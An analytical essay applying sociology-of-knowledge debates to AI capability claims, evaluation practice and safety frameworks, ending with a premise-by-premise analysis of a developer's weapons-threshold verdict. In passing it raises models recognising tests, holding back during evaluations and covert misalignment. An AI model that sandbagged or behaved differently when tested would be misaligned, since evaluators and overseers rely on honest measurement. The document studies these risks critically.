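Puddephatt also objects that even if parents beat their children exactly as before, doctors knew more about the results. Paediatric radiologists had used X-rays to show the long-term physical effects, and psychiatrists and paediatricians had evidence of psychological harm from their cases. The four-step argument moves directly from "the condition did not change" to a social explanation, which leaves out the possibility that people changed the definition because they had better evidence about an unchanged condition.

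In Puddephatt's reading, Woolgar and Pawluch wanted to describe how constructionists make their arguments persuasive, point out the inconsistency, and raise the possibility that nobody can write about society without it. Most replies dealt only with the inconsistency.

### Replies to the argument

In 1993, Peter Ibarra and John Kitsuse tried to remove the inconsistency by making no claims about conditions at all. They proposed to study the categories people use, such as "child abuse", along with their figures of speech and styles of making claims, such as protests and news stories. Under this stricter programme, a sociologist may report that a newspaper called marijuana harmless, but may not add that the drug itself had not changed.

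Puddephatt doubts that anyone can follow this programme consistently. A researcher has to work out from print or a recording what somebody claimed, and can get it wrong, as with any other fact. His example is a study of the term "Stockholm syndrome", which Pawluch co-wrote and he admires. The study takes no position on whether hostages really do bond with their captors, but it does claim that the term began with a hostage case in Sweden, that it spread through psychiatry and criminology to other subjects, and that people use it to dismiss views they disagree with. These are factual claims about the world, and Puddephatt thinks they are the best parts of the study.

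Anyone who analyses AI developers' announcements faces the same difficulty. When OpenAI goes from saying a model is "treated as" High to saying it is "assessed at" High, a reader has to decide whether the company is still making the same claim before asking whether the claim is true.

Joel Best accepted that constructionists make assumptions about conditions, and argued that they should. His example was Satanism in the United States in the 1980s, when talk shows carried warnings of blood cults that practised sexual abuse and human sacrifice. A strict constructionist could study the police officers, social workers and journalists who spread the warnings, but not whether anyone was actually worshipping Satan, or why the warnings appeared in the 1980s and not the 1960s. Best thought consistency was not worth giving up these questions. He also denied that studying claims means debunking them,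 since "calling a statement a claim does not discredit it."

Hier objects that Best's approach brings back the selective doubt that Woolgar and Pawluch criticised. It can also make claims look like products of their time alone, rather than partly of the people who make them. Hier would rather return to Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's *The Social Construction of Reality* (1966), which describes how people create institutions and then experience them as facts that they cannot wish away.

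Puddephatt's own answer draws on pragmatism, particularly the work of the American philosopher George Herbert Mead. On this view, knowledge of what people mean and knowledge of physical things both rest on inference, and people revise both when their expectations fail, so a researcher has no reason to trust one kind and doubt the other. Puddephatt suggests that researchers rely on what is settled and stay agnostic about what is still in dispute. He cites a study of oil fracking and earthquakes in Texas. Everyone agreed that both had increased, but they disagreed about whether fracking had caused the earthquakes. The researcher accepted the increase in earthquakes and stayed neutral about its cause.

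Woolgar does not think the problem has a solution, because every analysis doubts some things and takes others for granted. He recommends noticing what an analysis takes for granted and asking whether it could be otherwise. He calls this attitude "strident agnosticism", which means refusing to accept any available definition of a problem and not promoting another. *The politics of methodological reality practices of everyday life* takes a similar view and adds that people also doubt selectively in ordinary life.

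Some sociologists find this agnosticism useless in practice. Puddephatt describes Dello Buono's 2015 presidential address to the Society for the Study of Social Problems, which called for moving beyond constructionism because its neutrality left it unable to address the structure of modern capitalism. Woolgar replies that conventional sociology has not solved such problems either. This is a fair point about sociology's record, but it doesn't help a legislator who has to vote on a drug law. Agnosticism helps people find assumptions but is of little help in choosing between them. Best's and Puddephatt's approaches are more useful for decisions, provided that their users state which facts they rely on and why.

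### AI capabilities and evaluations as constructions

The sociologists Pinch and MacKenzie studied technical tests, and Grill's *Constructing Capabilities* (2024) later did something similar for generative AI. Grill calls capabilities "contested constructions", meaning that beliefs about what a model can do come out of benchmarks, product demonstrations, news stories and social media, and that people with different interests dispute them. He also calls them "situated accomplishments", because a model achieves something only together with a user, tools and a setting. For example, some users found that a chatbot gave better answers if they promised it a tip, and they spread the trick online, so people who had heard of it could do more with the same model.

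One of Grill's cases is Google's launch of its Gemini Ultra model in December 2023. Google reported a score of 90 percent on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects, compared with 86.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4, and listed the result under "general" capability. Grill objects that a single number gives a false impression of certainty, because the benchmark contains errors and results can vary widely with the prompts and scoring method.

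Grill also discusses research on "emergent" capabilities, which large models supposedly acquire suddenly. The researchers found that the choice of measure could create the appearance of a jump. Suppose that four models of increasing size complete each step of a task correctly 50, 70, 90 and 97 percent of the time, and that a full task has ten steps. The share of full tasks they complete without a mistake is then

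0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%, 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3%, 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%, 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 74%.

A plot of completed steps shows steady progress, while a plot of completed tasks shows two models that can do almost nothing followed by two that are suddenly useful. Grill concludes that emergence is partly a matter of perspective. That is true of the graph, but which measure is better depends on its purpose. If an attack fails whenever one of its ten steps fails, the share of full tasks completed is the better guide to danger, and the jump matters to defenders.

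The companies that sell these models also design and choose many of the tests, which Grill considers a conflict of interest. A lot of money can depend on one performance. When Google's chatbot Bard made a mistake in a product demonstration, the company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, examine how companies and governments talk about evaluations. They take their definition of a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which uses the term for an agreed way to carry out a technical process that experts develop and a recognised body usually approves. In most industries, people first agree on a standard and then use evaluations to check whether a product meets it. Abdu and Jacobs argue that in AI the evaluations come first and take the place of the standard. A company that writes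 its own test can then appear to have the authority of a standards body without having consulted anyone.

They find this language in company safety statements and in government. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with evaluations as a central part of its work. Their evidence is a selection of quotations and examples, which shows that people talk about evaluations as if they were standards, but not how often this has changed a policymaker's mind.

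Abdu and Jacobs interpret one of the quotations as a case for delaying regulation, but it could be read differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that the science of testing AI was much less developed than the science of testing aeroplanes and cars, and asked for funding for measurement. He also said the funding was needed to make testing and auditing effective, which someone who wanted regulation to work might say. The quotation alone doesn't show whether he was arguing for delay.

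Abdu and Jacobs's criticism applies only partly to safety frameworks, because a developer publishes its threshold before it tests a model against it. But the developer usually also writes the test and chooses the passing score, sometimes after consulting only a few outsiders, as OpenAI did for one of Astra's biology tests. Abdu and Jacobs want policymakers to ensure that standards come before evaluations and that the public interest is represented in both. They don't expect this to make the process apolitical. Powerful firms have sometimes promoted complicated standards to keep competitors out, and since around the 1980s some have formed small consortia that avoid wider consultation.

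Woolgar and Pawluch's criticism applies to these works too. Grill doubts what companies say about capabilities but treats the companies' interests as facts. Abdu and Jacobs write that the metaphor gives evaluations "unearned" authority, which assumes that they know how much authority evaluations have earned. Both works give reasons and may well be right. But interests, like capabilities, have to be inferred from evidence. Woolgar had already made this objection in 1981 to sociologists who explained scientific beliefs by the interests of social groups. Those sociologists regarded the beliefs as constructed but took the interests for granted.

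### Three things that may not have stayed the same

Woolgar and Pawluch's test is to identify what an argument treats as unchanged, then ask for evidence that it did not change. They did not write about AI, so applying the test to capability thresholds extends their argument.

| What visibly changed | What the argument treats as unchanged | What may also have changed |
|---|---|---|
| The text of the threshold | The model | The tools people use with it, and what testers know about it |
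| The surroundings | The threshold | How dangerous a model at the threshold is |
| The access configuration | The test | What the score measures |

When Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons in August 2026, a critic might have argued that the change must have served the company, because the models were the same before and after. This reasoning has the same form as the marijuana argument.

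When a model is already on sale, the critic can often show that its weights did not change, but the danger depends on more than the weights. GPT-4 Turbo became far better at exploiting memory flaws when a second team gave it better software. This is roughly the AI equivalent of marijuana becoming stronger. What people know about the danger can also change. OpenAI reached a firmer verdict on Astra within a month, mostly because it had run more tests. A critic who noticed only that the verdict changed while the model stayed much the same would miss the extra testing, which best explains the change.

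Anthropic still had an obvious interest in a threshold that its models would not cross, but the critic needs evidence about what the company knew when it rewrote the text. An internal estimate that the next model would cross the old threshold but not the new one would be strong evidence of self-interest. New research showing that the old wording described the wrong threat would be evidence against it.

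Developers can make the same mistake to their own advantage. A developer who says "We haven't changed the model, so last year's rating still applies" also assumes that nothing relevant outside the weights has changed.

**The surroundings can change while the threshold stays fixed.** The same test result can then correspond to a different level of danger, so a company can't show that its standards are as strict as ever just by leaving them unedited. Suppose that its threshold is the ability to break into a typical company network, and that in 2024 its evaluators built a test network where employees log in with only a password. Suppose also that 60 percent of companies worked this way then and 20 percent do now. A model that can break into every such network, and no others, would get a perfect score both times, even though the share of companies it could break into has fallen by two-thirds.

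Here the danger fell while the text and the score stayed the same, but it could also rise, for example if more criminals started using the model. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity refers to "reasonably hardened" targets, and what counts as reasonable will change as defences improve, even if the wording doesn't. OpenAI's biology threshold has the opposite weakness, because its baseline stays at the tools of 2021 while attackers get new ones.

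A year without a disaster after models pass a threshold does not by itself show that the threshold was never worth worrying about. Some critics might argue that it does, but this assumes that people used the models under the conditions the threshold described. If a developer added safeguards when its model crossed the threshold, those safeguards may have prevented a disaster. The absence of a disaster may also be luck. Even if a model raised the yearly chance of a disaster to 1 in 20, there would be a 95 percent chance of a year without one.

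**The test is fixed and the access configuration changes.** Two models can take the same test under different conditions. Suppose that a model solves 30 percent of a set of hacking tasks when it gets one attempt at each. If the attempts are independent and every task is equally hard, giving its successor five attempts would raise the score to

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%,

even if the successor were no better. A chart labelled with only the name of the test would show a huge gain in capability.

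Google's comparison of Gemini Ultra with GPT-4 had this flaw. According to Google's technical report, Gemini scored 90 percent with a method that drew on 32 sampled answers with written-out reasoning, while GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent with a simpler prompt containing five example questions. On the same questions with the simpler prompt, Gemini scored 83.7 percent, below GPT-4, so the ranking of the two models depended on the prompting method.

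Claims about safeguards can go wrong in the same way. The results of testers' attempts to trick Anthropic's biological classifiers applied to a model with the classifiers running, but not to the model Anthropic's contractors were using.

The simplest check is often to run the older model again under the new conditions. If its score also rises from 30 to 83 percent, the conditions explain the gain. If it stays near 30, the new model is probably better. Developers can do this quickly for most automated tests, but a laboratory trial with human volunteers would take months to repeat.

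### Hype, cover and the interests behind them

Critics of AI companies often say either that warnings about dangerous models are hype to make ordinary software look powerful, or that reassuring ratings are cover for releasing models the companies know to be dangerous. Both groups of critics explain what companies say by what they stand to gain, because they assume that the companies are misstating the danger. The first group assumes that the real danger is low, and the second that it is high.

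The dispute is about the level of danger, so by Puddephatt's rule each critic has to argue for a view of it and may not treat it as settled. If the hype critic has a good study showing that a model can't find software flaws, that study is enough to refute the company's warning. A theory about marketing may then explain why the company got it wrong, but it can't replace the study. Similarly, a cover critic has a strong case if they show that a company left a successful attack out of its report, but not if they show only that the company wanted to release the model.

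It is also easy to find an interest behind almost any statement a developer makes. A developer can sell a model's skill at finding software flaws to security teams, but the same skill worries regulators. The most convenient message for the developer may be that its model is extremely capable and well controlled, so the hype critic can point to the first claim and the cover critic to the second. Abdu and Jacobs point out that people use evaluations as marketing and as evidence for or against regulation. A large company might warn of danger to encourage expensive rules that smaller rivals can't afford, or deny the danger to avoid rules altogether. An explanation that would have fitted whatever the company said gives no reason to think this particular statement is false.

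Critics have interests too. A researcher who studies catastrophic risks may find it easier to get funding if the risks seem large, and a writer who has called AI overrated for ten years has a reputation to protect. People who dismiss a developer's claims because the developer benefits from them should be ready to apply the same standard to critics they agree with.

A company's interests affect how much weight to give its unsupported announcements. Suppose that a company would announce a dangerous capability 90 percent of the time if its model had one, and 45 percent of the time if it didn't. The announcement then doubles the odds that the model has the capability. If the company wants attention so much that it would make the announcement 90 percent of the time in both cases, the announcement isn't evidence for or against the capability, and readers should not change their beliefs. An admission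 that hurts the company, such as Anthropic's disclosure of the gap in its biological filters, is usually better evidence, because the company has little reason to invent it.

The disclosure also shows a weakness in Puddephatt's rule. Before August 2026, outsiders had no apparent reason to dispute that the filters were running on all the traffic they were meant to cover. An analyst who relied on whatever was uncontested would have accepted this false claim. Nobody contested it because nobody outside the company could check it. Before treating a point as settled, it helps to ask whether anyone could have disputed it. Woolgar's habit of asking whether things could be otherwise is more useful here because it applies to statements that nobody is disputing.

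None of this makes a capability claim false. *Where Technology Leads, the Problems Follow*, a study of the Dutch contact-tracing app, follows the philosopher Ian Hacking in asking constructivists to specify what people have constructed. For Astra's biology test, people constructed the tasks, the passing score and the category called Critical. Astra failed, but would have passed if the passing score had been low enough. Once the test's designers had fixed the tasks and the scoring, though, they could not choose Astra's score. In the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's staff chose the browser, but whether the attack worked depended on the code.

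A constructed threshold can also have real effects, like the institutions Berger and Luckmann describe. OpenAI's employees wrote the definition of Critical and could have written a different one, but it still led the company to pause some of its work on Astra.

A social explanation of a belief can even be correct without settling whether the belief is true. Puddephatt recounts the case of Joseph Weber, a physicist who claimed to have detected gravitational waves. His rivals argued that his readings were only noise, and he lost his funding. The sociologist Harry Collins concluded that the rivals won partly on the evidence and partly by damaging Weber's credibility. In 2016 scientists with a far more sensitive detector announced that they had found gravitational waves. This did not prove that Weber had detected any, but it settled that the waves exist, which a study of his reputation could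 not have done.

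## Methods for finding the premises of an evaluation report

Safety engineers, intelligence analysts, military planners and policy researchers have all developed procedures for finding what an argument takes for granted. These procedures produce lists of premises to check and tend to catch different ones, but they can't show whether a premise is true. As a test case, suppose a report claims that "The model does not give novices significant help with a biological weapon," and its only evidence is a two-day trial in which two hundred adults wrote plans with or without the model.

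### Claim trees and defeaters

Safety cases, the structured safety arguments mentioned earlier, come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for AI developers to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Engineers often draw the argument as a tree. They start with the main claim and all the evidence for it, and then:

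1. Write the claim at the top, with the setting it applies to.
2. Write underneath it the smaller claims that would together make it true.
3. Divide those claims in the same way until each rests directly on a piece of evidence.
4. At each join, write down why the lower claims are enough to establish the upper one.
5. Look for defeaters, which are facts that would break a step.

For the invented sentence, the smaller claims might be that the model doesn't help novices plan, obtain materials or do the laboratory work. The trial supports only the claim about planning, so the other two have no evidence. Inferring the original sentence from these claims also requires a reason to think that no other stages matter. Looking for that reason might reveal that the tree leaves out releasing the weapon.

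A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, the evidence for it, or the inference from that evidence to the claim. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University named each kind, borrowing partly from the philosopher John Pollock.

| Kind of defeater | What it attacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | The claim | In a second trial, novices with the model write much better plans |
| Undermining | The evidence | Half of the comparison group secretly used another chatbot |
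| Undercutting | The step from evidence to claim | Two days were too short for beginners to learn to use the model well |

The Carnegie Mellon engineers then look for evidence against each defeater, and become more confident in the claim as they eliminate more of them. But eliminating nine defeaters out of ten doesn't make the claim 90 percent likely, because the tenth may be the most plausible.

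A tree also has no natural end, since a critic can question the reason at every join and then the reason for that reason. In a short dialogue by Lewis Carroll from 1895, a tortoise accepts two premises but won't accept the conclusion until Achilles writes down, as a third premise, that the conclusion follows from them. The tortoise then demands a fourth premise linking the first three to the conclusion, and so on forever. If a regulator demanded every premise, no developer could finish a safety case. Someone has to decide which premises matter enough to write down, and intelligence analysts and military planners have useful rules for this.

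### The key assumptions check

*A Tradecraft Primer* (2009), the US Central Intelligence Agency's guide to structured analysis, includes a method called the key assumptions check. A group of analysts writes its current judgement where everyone can see it, then lists every premise, stated or unstated, that it accepted in reaching that judgement. For each premise, the group asks why it must be true and whether it would hold under all conditions. The group removes any premise that the judgement doesn't need. For the rest, the analysts record how confident they are and what information would change their minds.

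The primer's example is the 2002 search for the Washington-area sniper. Investigators thought they were probably looking for a white man in a white van. The two men they arrested were Black and were driving a blue car. A check could have shown how little evidence there was for the van and kept the police from neglecting other vehicles, though it would not have identified the two men.

In a later version of the method, the analysts sort the surviving premises by how well supported they are. For the invented sentence, the sorting might look like this:

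| Premise | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The graders could recognise a workable plan | Solid | They were experts and usually agreed with one another |
| Two days were enough to learn to use the model | True with caveats | Most people's results had stopped improving, but an attacker could practise for months |
| A model that doesn't improve plans won't improve laboratory work | Unsupported | The trial didn't test laboratory work |

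The result depends heavily on who takes part. MacKenzie's work on missile guidance suggests including the people who ran the tests, because they know the weak points of their own measurements, as well as someone who distrusts the conclusion. A group made up only of people who use the results may rate almost everything as solid.

### Premises that could fail later

James Dewar and his colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War. The method examines a plan, which for an AI developer would be a decision such as releasing a model without biological filters. Dewar calls a premise load-bearing if its failure would force a significant change to the plan. A premise is vulnerable if some plausible event could make it fail during the plan's lifetime. Planners concentrate on premises that are both load-bearing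 and vulnerable.

Suppose that a company releases its model without filters because of the two-day trial.

| Premise | Load-bearing | Vulnerable | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices who write no better plans will do no better in a laboratory | Yes | Yes | Beginners report that the model fixed their failed experiments |
| DNA suppliers will keep screening their orders | Yes | Yes | A large supplier stops screening |
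| Making biological weapons will stay illegal | Yes | No | None needed |
| Every participant described their schooling accurately | No | Yes | None needed |

Dewar calls such a sign a signpost. Planners also choose shaping actions, which make a premise less likely to fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for it to fail. The company could take a shaping action by helping suppliers pay for screening, and a hedging action by building the filters now and switching them on at the first signpost.

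This gives a reasonable answer to Carroll's tortoise, since a developer can stop once the remaining premises are either very unlikely to fail or unimportant to the decision. The answer depends on how long the plan must work. A company that keeps control of its model can limit the plan to six months and then review it. If a company publishes the weights instead, the plan has no end date, and many premises that looked safe for six months could fail. The planners must also judge which events are plausible, so this method won't protect them from a danger that none of them can imagine.

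### Bacchi's questions about the problem itself

With the methods above, the analyst accepts the question that a claim is meant to answer. The political scientist Carol Bacchi developed a way to examine that question, most fully in *Analysing Policy* (2009). She starts with what a policy proposes to do and works backwards to what policymakers must think the problem is. For example, a government that responds to the small number of women in senior jobs by offering women training courses represents the problem as women's lack of training. It would represent the problem quite differently if it instead changed how employers promote people.

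Bacchi asks six questions about a policy:

1. What does it represent the problem to be?
2. What assumptions underlie this representation?
3. How did the representation come about?
4. What does it leave out, and could people think about the problem differently?
5. What effects does it have, and on whom?
6. How have people spread and defended it, and how could others challenge it?

She then tells analysts to apply the same questions to their own proposals, much as Woolgar recommends examining one's own assumptions.

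A safety framework that responds to biological danger with filters represents the problem as users making harmful requests. It leaves out the decision to train a model that can fulfill them and the competition that makes it hard for one company to wait. Barnett and Thiergart's own proposal, that developers should justify their premises to regulators, represents the problem as poorly supported inferences. It leaves out the possibility that a developer understands its premises and releases the model anyway.

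Bacchi's fourth question always has an answer, because every policy leaves something out, and she gives no simple rule for deciding which omissions are serious. Someone may agree that a framework leaves out competition and still need to know whether the model helps novices. Her questions are probably most useful before the other methods, while there is still time to change what the evaluators test.

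### Reporting checklists

Readers can't examine a premise that the developer doesn't report, such as which safeguards were on during a test. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and cite earlier standards as models, including the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials. They include examples of good reporting and a three-page template for developers.

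Their checklist has 28 questions in six groups. Some of the questions are alternatives, because a test may have human or automated graders and may or may not have a human comparison group.

| Group | Some of what the developer should report | Premise a reader can then examine |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The threat model, and any results that would rule a capability in or out | The test has a bearing on the harm |
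| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the scoring method, how often graders agreed | The scoring separates good answers from bad ones |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards that were active, the prompting methods | The test brought out what the model can do |
| Model performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs | The score isn't a fluke |
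| Baseline | Who the human participants were, or why there were none | The comparison is fair |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would falsify it, any notable disagreements | The results could have changed the verdict |

To use the checklist, a reader looks in a published report for an answer to each question and marks the gaps. OpenAI's report on its o3 model included a version of ProtocolQA, an existing test of laboratory protocols, that the company had changed from multiple choice to open-ended questions. McCaslin and colleagues think such a change can improve a test, but outsiders can't follow it unless the developer documents it well. Without that documentation, outsiders might compare the new score with older ones and conclude that the model had got worse.

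To answer the interpretation questions, developers should go beyond ordinary documentation and state how long they had to interpret the results before deployment, whether they set the falsification conditions in advance, and how they expect models to perform in the near future. Even with a good test, a team that receives its results the evening before a release has little chance to change the decision.

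McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard to grade the reporting of a test, not its quality, so a developer could score very well by clearly describing a bad test. The standard covers only benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), though an appendix gives preliminary guidance on studies of human participants. Many of its questions would still suit the trial behind the invented sentence, especially the one about what result would have shown that the model had the capability.

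Checklists and safety cases can both turn into box-ticking. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the people preparing it had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because Nimrods had flown for 30 years, and that the work had become a paperwork exercise.

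A checklist also does little to prevent dishonesty. McCaslin and colleagues mention Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning for the AI industry. An AI developer could similarly give a false answer to every question. But inspectors and whistleblowers can disprove a specific false statement more easily than a vague one, so detailed reporting would at least make such deception riskier.

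### Declare, justify or halt

Barnett and Thiergart offer a ready-made list of premises for capability evaluations, though they don't claim it is complete. Three premises concern existing models and seven concern forecasts about future ones. They published the list in 2024, so the right-hand column shows what they thought developers could justify then.

| Assumption | Could developers justify it? |
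|---|---|
| **Existing models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | Possibly for misuse by people, much harder for an AI system acting alone |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks can't do the dangerous task | Possibly for misuse, unclear for a system acting alone |
| Evaluators have brought out the model's full relevant abilities | Possibly for misuse, unclear for a system acting alone |
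| **Future models** | |
| Evaluators have considered every route that the next models could use | Not yet for misuse, not feasible for a system acting alone |
| The proxy tasks are a good measure of the precursor capabilities | As for existing models |
| A model can't get the dangerous capability without the precursors | Not rigorously |
| Evaluators have brought out the precursor capabilities | As for existing models |
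| Enough computing power separates the precursors from the danger to leave time for a warning | No |
| Evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable | Perhaps, if developers report it honestly |
| Forecasts of future capabilities are accurate | Not without a track record, which didn't exist |

The last two assumptions are easy to overlook. A forecaster who tracks only computing power could miss a gain from better data or a new training method. Forecasters might also never build a good track record, because only a few more generations of models may appear before a dangerous one does.

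Barnett and Thiergart want developers to list and defend their assumptions, and independent experts to review that defence. They say development and certain deployments should not continue if tests show that a system is sufficiently likely to be dangerous, or that future systems will reach that point before precautions are ready. The same applies if the developer's list is missing or inadequate. For high-risk systems, they say the assumptions must hold with "very high probability".

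That standard becomes very demanding when it covers several assumptions at once. If three independent assumptions are each 95 percent likely to be true, the chance that all three are true is about 86 percent. With ten, the chance is about 60 percent. To be 95 percent sure of all ten, a developer would need to be about 99.5 percent sure of each. These figures describe how likely the whole argument is to hold, but the model could still be harmless if an assumption failed.

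Barnett and Thiergart judged that developers in 2024 couldn't justify several of the assumptions about future models, so their rule, applied strictly, would have stopped the development of high-risk systems immediately. A supporter can reply that a burden of proof is meant to do this, and that the same rule would stop an aircraft maker who couldn't explain why a wing would hold. But the aircraft maker can draw on decades of tests and accepted standards, and AI regulators would have much less to go on when deciding what counts as an adequate justification. Requiring developers to declare their assumptions seems useful even where regulators disagree about when to halt development, because it takes little effort and shows everyone what the disagreement is about.

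Some premises could be dangerous to publish. A list of every route to a biological attack that evaluators had considered would help attackers and might also show them which routes the evaluators had missed. Barnett and Thiergart would exempt from disclosure anything that alerts malicious people to new threats. McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving hazardous details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as an AI security institute, and publishing that body's statement. For its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) showed the redacted text to METR and to an internal review team. This is a sensible compromise, but it adds the premise that the reviewer had the time, skill and independence to object.

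### What developers already declare

Anthropic has gone some way towards declaring its premises. Its 2025 pilot report made three key claims about Claude Opus 4, including that the model was not very reliable on highly complex tasks. In the headings of the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic numbered its claims about sabotage but gave them labels such as "Prior expectations", which can't be true or false. In the August report, Anthropic used full statements that a reader can dispute. It based its rating of the risk from misalignment on eight of them:

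1. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.
2. The expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely.
4. The expected harm from unknown, severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to mitigate catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment.
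7. "Threat modeling is sufficient".
8. The risk from misalignment that somebody deliberately engineered is low.

Claim 3 rests on four supporting claims, which draw on experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the training of the current models and the company's alignment tests. Two of the four conclude only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four make a strong case only if they wouldn't all fail together. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If so, both the current alignment tests and the experience with earlier models could be weaker evidence, since much of what a company knows about its old models also comes from tests.

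Claim 7 is the first assumption on Barnett and Thiergart's list, and the rest of the argument depends on it. If Anthropic has missed a route to catastrophe, safeguards on the known routes may not help. Yet the 186-page report discusses Claim 7 in about two pages and Claim 3 in about twelve. Claim 7 could still be true, but it is hard to defend. Ziosi and colleagues call frameworks for anticipating misuse "immature", particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on their prompts, tools and surroundings. Anthropic had also recently missed a route elsewhere in its work, the contractor platforms where its biological filters were off.

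The numbered claims cover misalignment. Anthropic argued less formally about automated research and about chemical and biological weapons, although its conclusions about weapons depend on just as many premises.

In its September 2026 guidelines, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubted that they could yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not internal or external deployment.

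According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, and any one of them could veto the training run. Managers responsible for a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, which gives them a reason to read it properly, as the Nimrod's safety case needed to be read. It could also make them reluctant to record a premise that looks weak. Since all the reviewers work for OpenAI, outsiders would still need to see the finished arguments to check them.

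By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases. A safety case written before training has an advantage over a system card written afterwards because its writers have to say what they expect before they see the results, which can then prove them wrong.

### A worked example: Claude Opus 5.5 and novel weapons

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it wrote in the system card that it treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. CB-2 now means the ability to replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. The card's executive summary gives two pieces of evidence for the verdict. Across Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already placed below CB-2. Opus 5.5 also did not improve on several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos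 5.1.

A reader can find at least seven premises by working down from the claim, as in a claim tree, and looking for a defeater at each step. A premise counts as "stated" only if it appears in the executive summary of either model's system card.

| Premise | Stated? | What supports it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 is below CB-2 | Yes, "with some uncertainty" | Anthropic's tests of that model | Better tools let Mythos 5.1 do a scarce expert's job |
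| Similar scores mean similar ability to replace an expert | No | The range of tests | The scores are close only because both models are near the maximum |
| Mythos 5.1 is far enough below the line that a modest gain doesn't cross it | No | Its disqualifying weaknesses | Mythos 5.1 was only just below |
| The weaknesses that remain are enough to disqualify Opus 5.5 | Partly | Anthropic's judgement that they limit the model's ability to replace experts | A user with ordinary training can correct for them |
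| The tests brought out the model's best work | No | Anthropic's general practice of testing versions without safety training | A new prompt or tool raises the scores a lot, or the model held back |
| Being cheaper or faster doesn't take a model over the line | No | Nothing in either summary | Many cheap attempts together match one expert |
| Scarce expertise is what limits the development of novel weapons | Yes | Anthropic's threat model | A group that has experts needs only to save time |

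The CB-2 verdict on Opus 5.5 clearly depends on the premise about Mythos 5.1, because it rests mostly on a comparison of the two models. Anthropic held its judgement of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", but the summary for Opus 5.5 gives the CB-2 verdict without that phrase. If Anthropic was 85 percent sure about Mythos 5.1, and 95 percent sure that a modest difference wouldn't take Opus 5.5 over the threshold, the comparison would leave it only about 80 percent sure about Opus 5.5. It would need evidence beyond the models' resemblance, such as new tests, to be more confident.

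The premise about the remaining weaknesses depends on the wording. Anthropic writes that these weaknesses "limit" the model's ability to substitute for scarce experts, which is weaker than saying that they prevent it. Anthropic also says that the model didn't improve on "several" of the disqualifying weaknesses, which leaves open whether the model improved on others. This doesn't matter if each weakness is disqualifying by itself, but if Mythos 5.1 fell short because of all of them together, fixing some could be enough to cross the threshold.

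In *Claude Opus 5*, Mowshowitz noticed the premise about cost in an earlier verdict of the same kind. Anthropic had judged Opus 5 to be below the risk thresholds because it was roughly as capable as Mythos 5, which hadn't passed them. He agreed, provided that Anthropic had confirmed that half the price and somewhat greater speed didn't change the answer. In the earlier example, 100 attempts at a 1 percent success rate gave a 63 percent chance of at least one success. At half the price, a group could afford 200 attempts, which would raise its chance to 87 percent. The group would still have to recognise the good answer among 199 bad ones, which may take an expert. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic says that the new model costs 40 percent less to run than Opus 5 on typical work, so the premise is more important now.

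The last premise in the table concerns what the verdict means for safety. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's August report found that its models didn't meet the reworded threshold, but acknowledged that they may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors. So even if the "not CB-2" verdict is correct, a reader who takes it to mean "little help with novel weapons" is adding a premise that Anthropic doesn't accept.

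Outside testing does little to settle these questions. Anthropic named METR as one of the external evaluators of Opus 5.5. But METR (2026) tested for effects on AI research and development, and wrote that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any specific threshold. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so.

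Dewar's method also involves identifying what would signal a failure and how Anthropic has hedged against one. A useful signpost would be a later model that overcomes one of the disqualifying weaknesses. Another would be a rise in how much expert work a model saves, although the graders' estimate of this nearly doubled between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 without changing Anthropic's verdict. As a hedge, Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. These would offer some protection if the verdict were wrong, but Anthropic chose them for models it also considered below CB-2.

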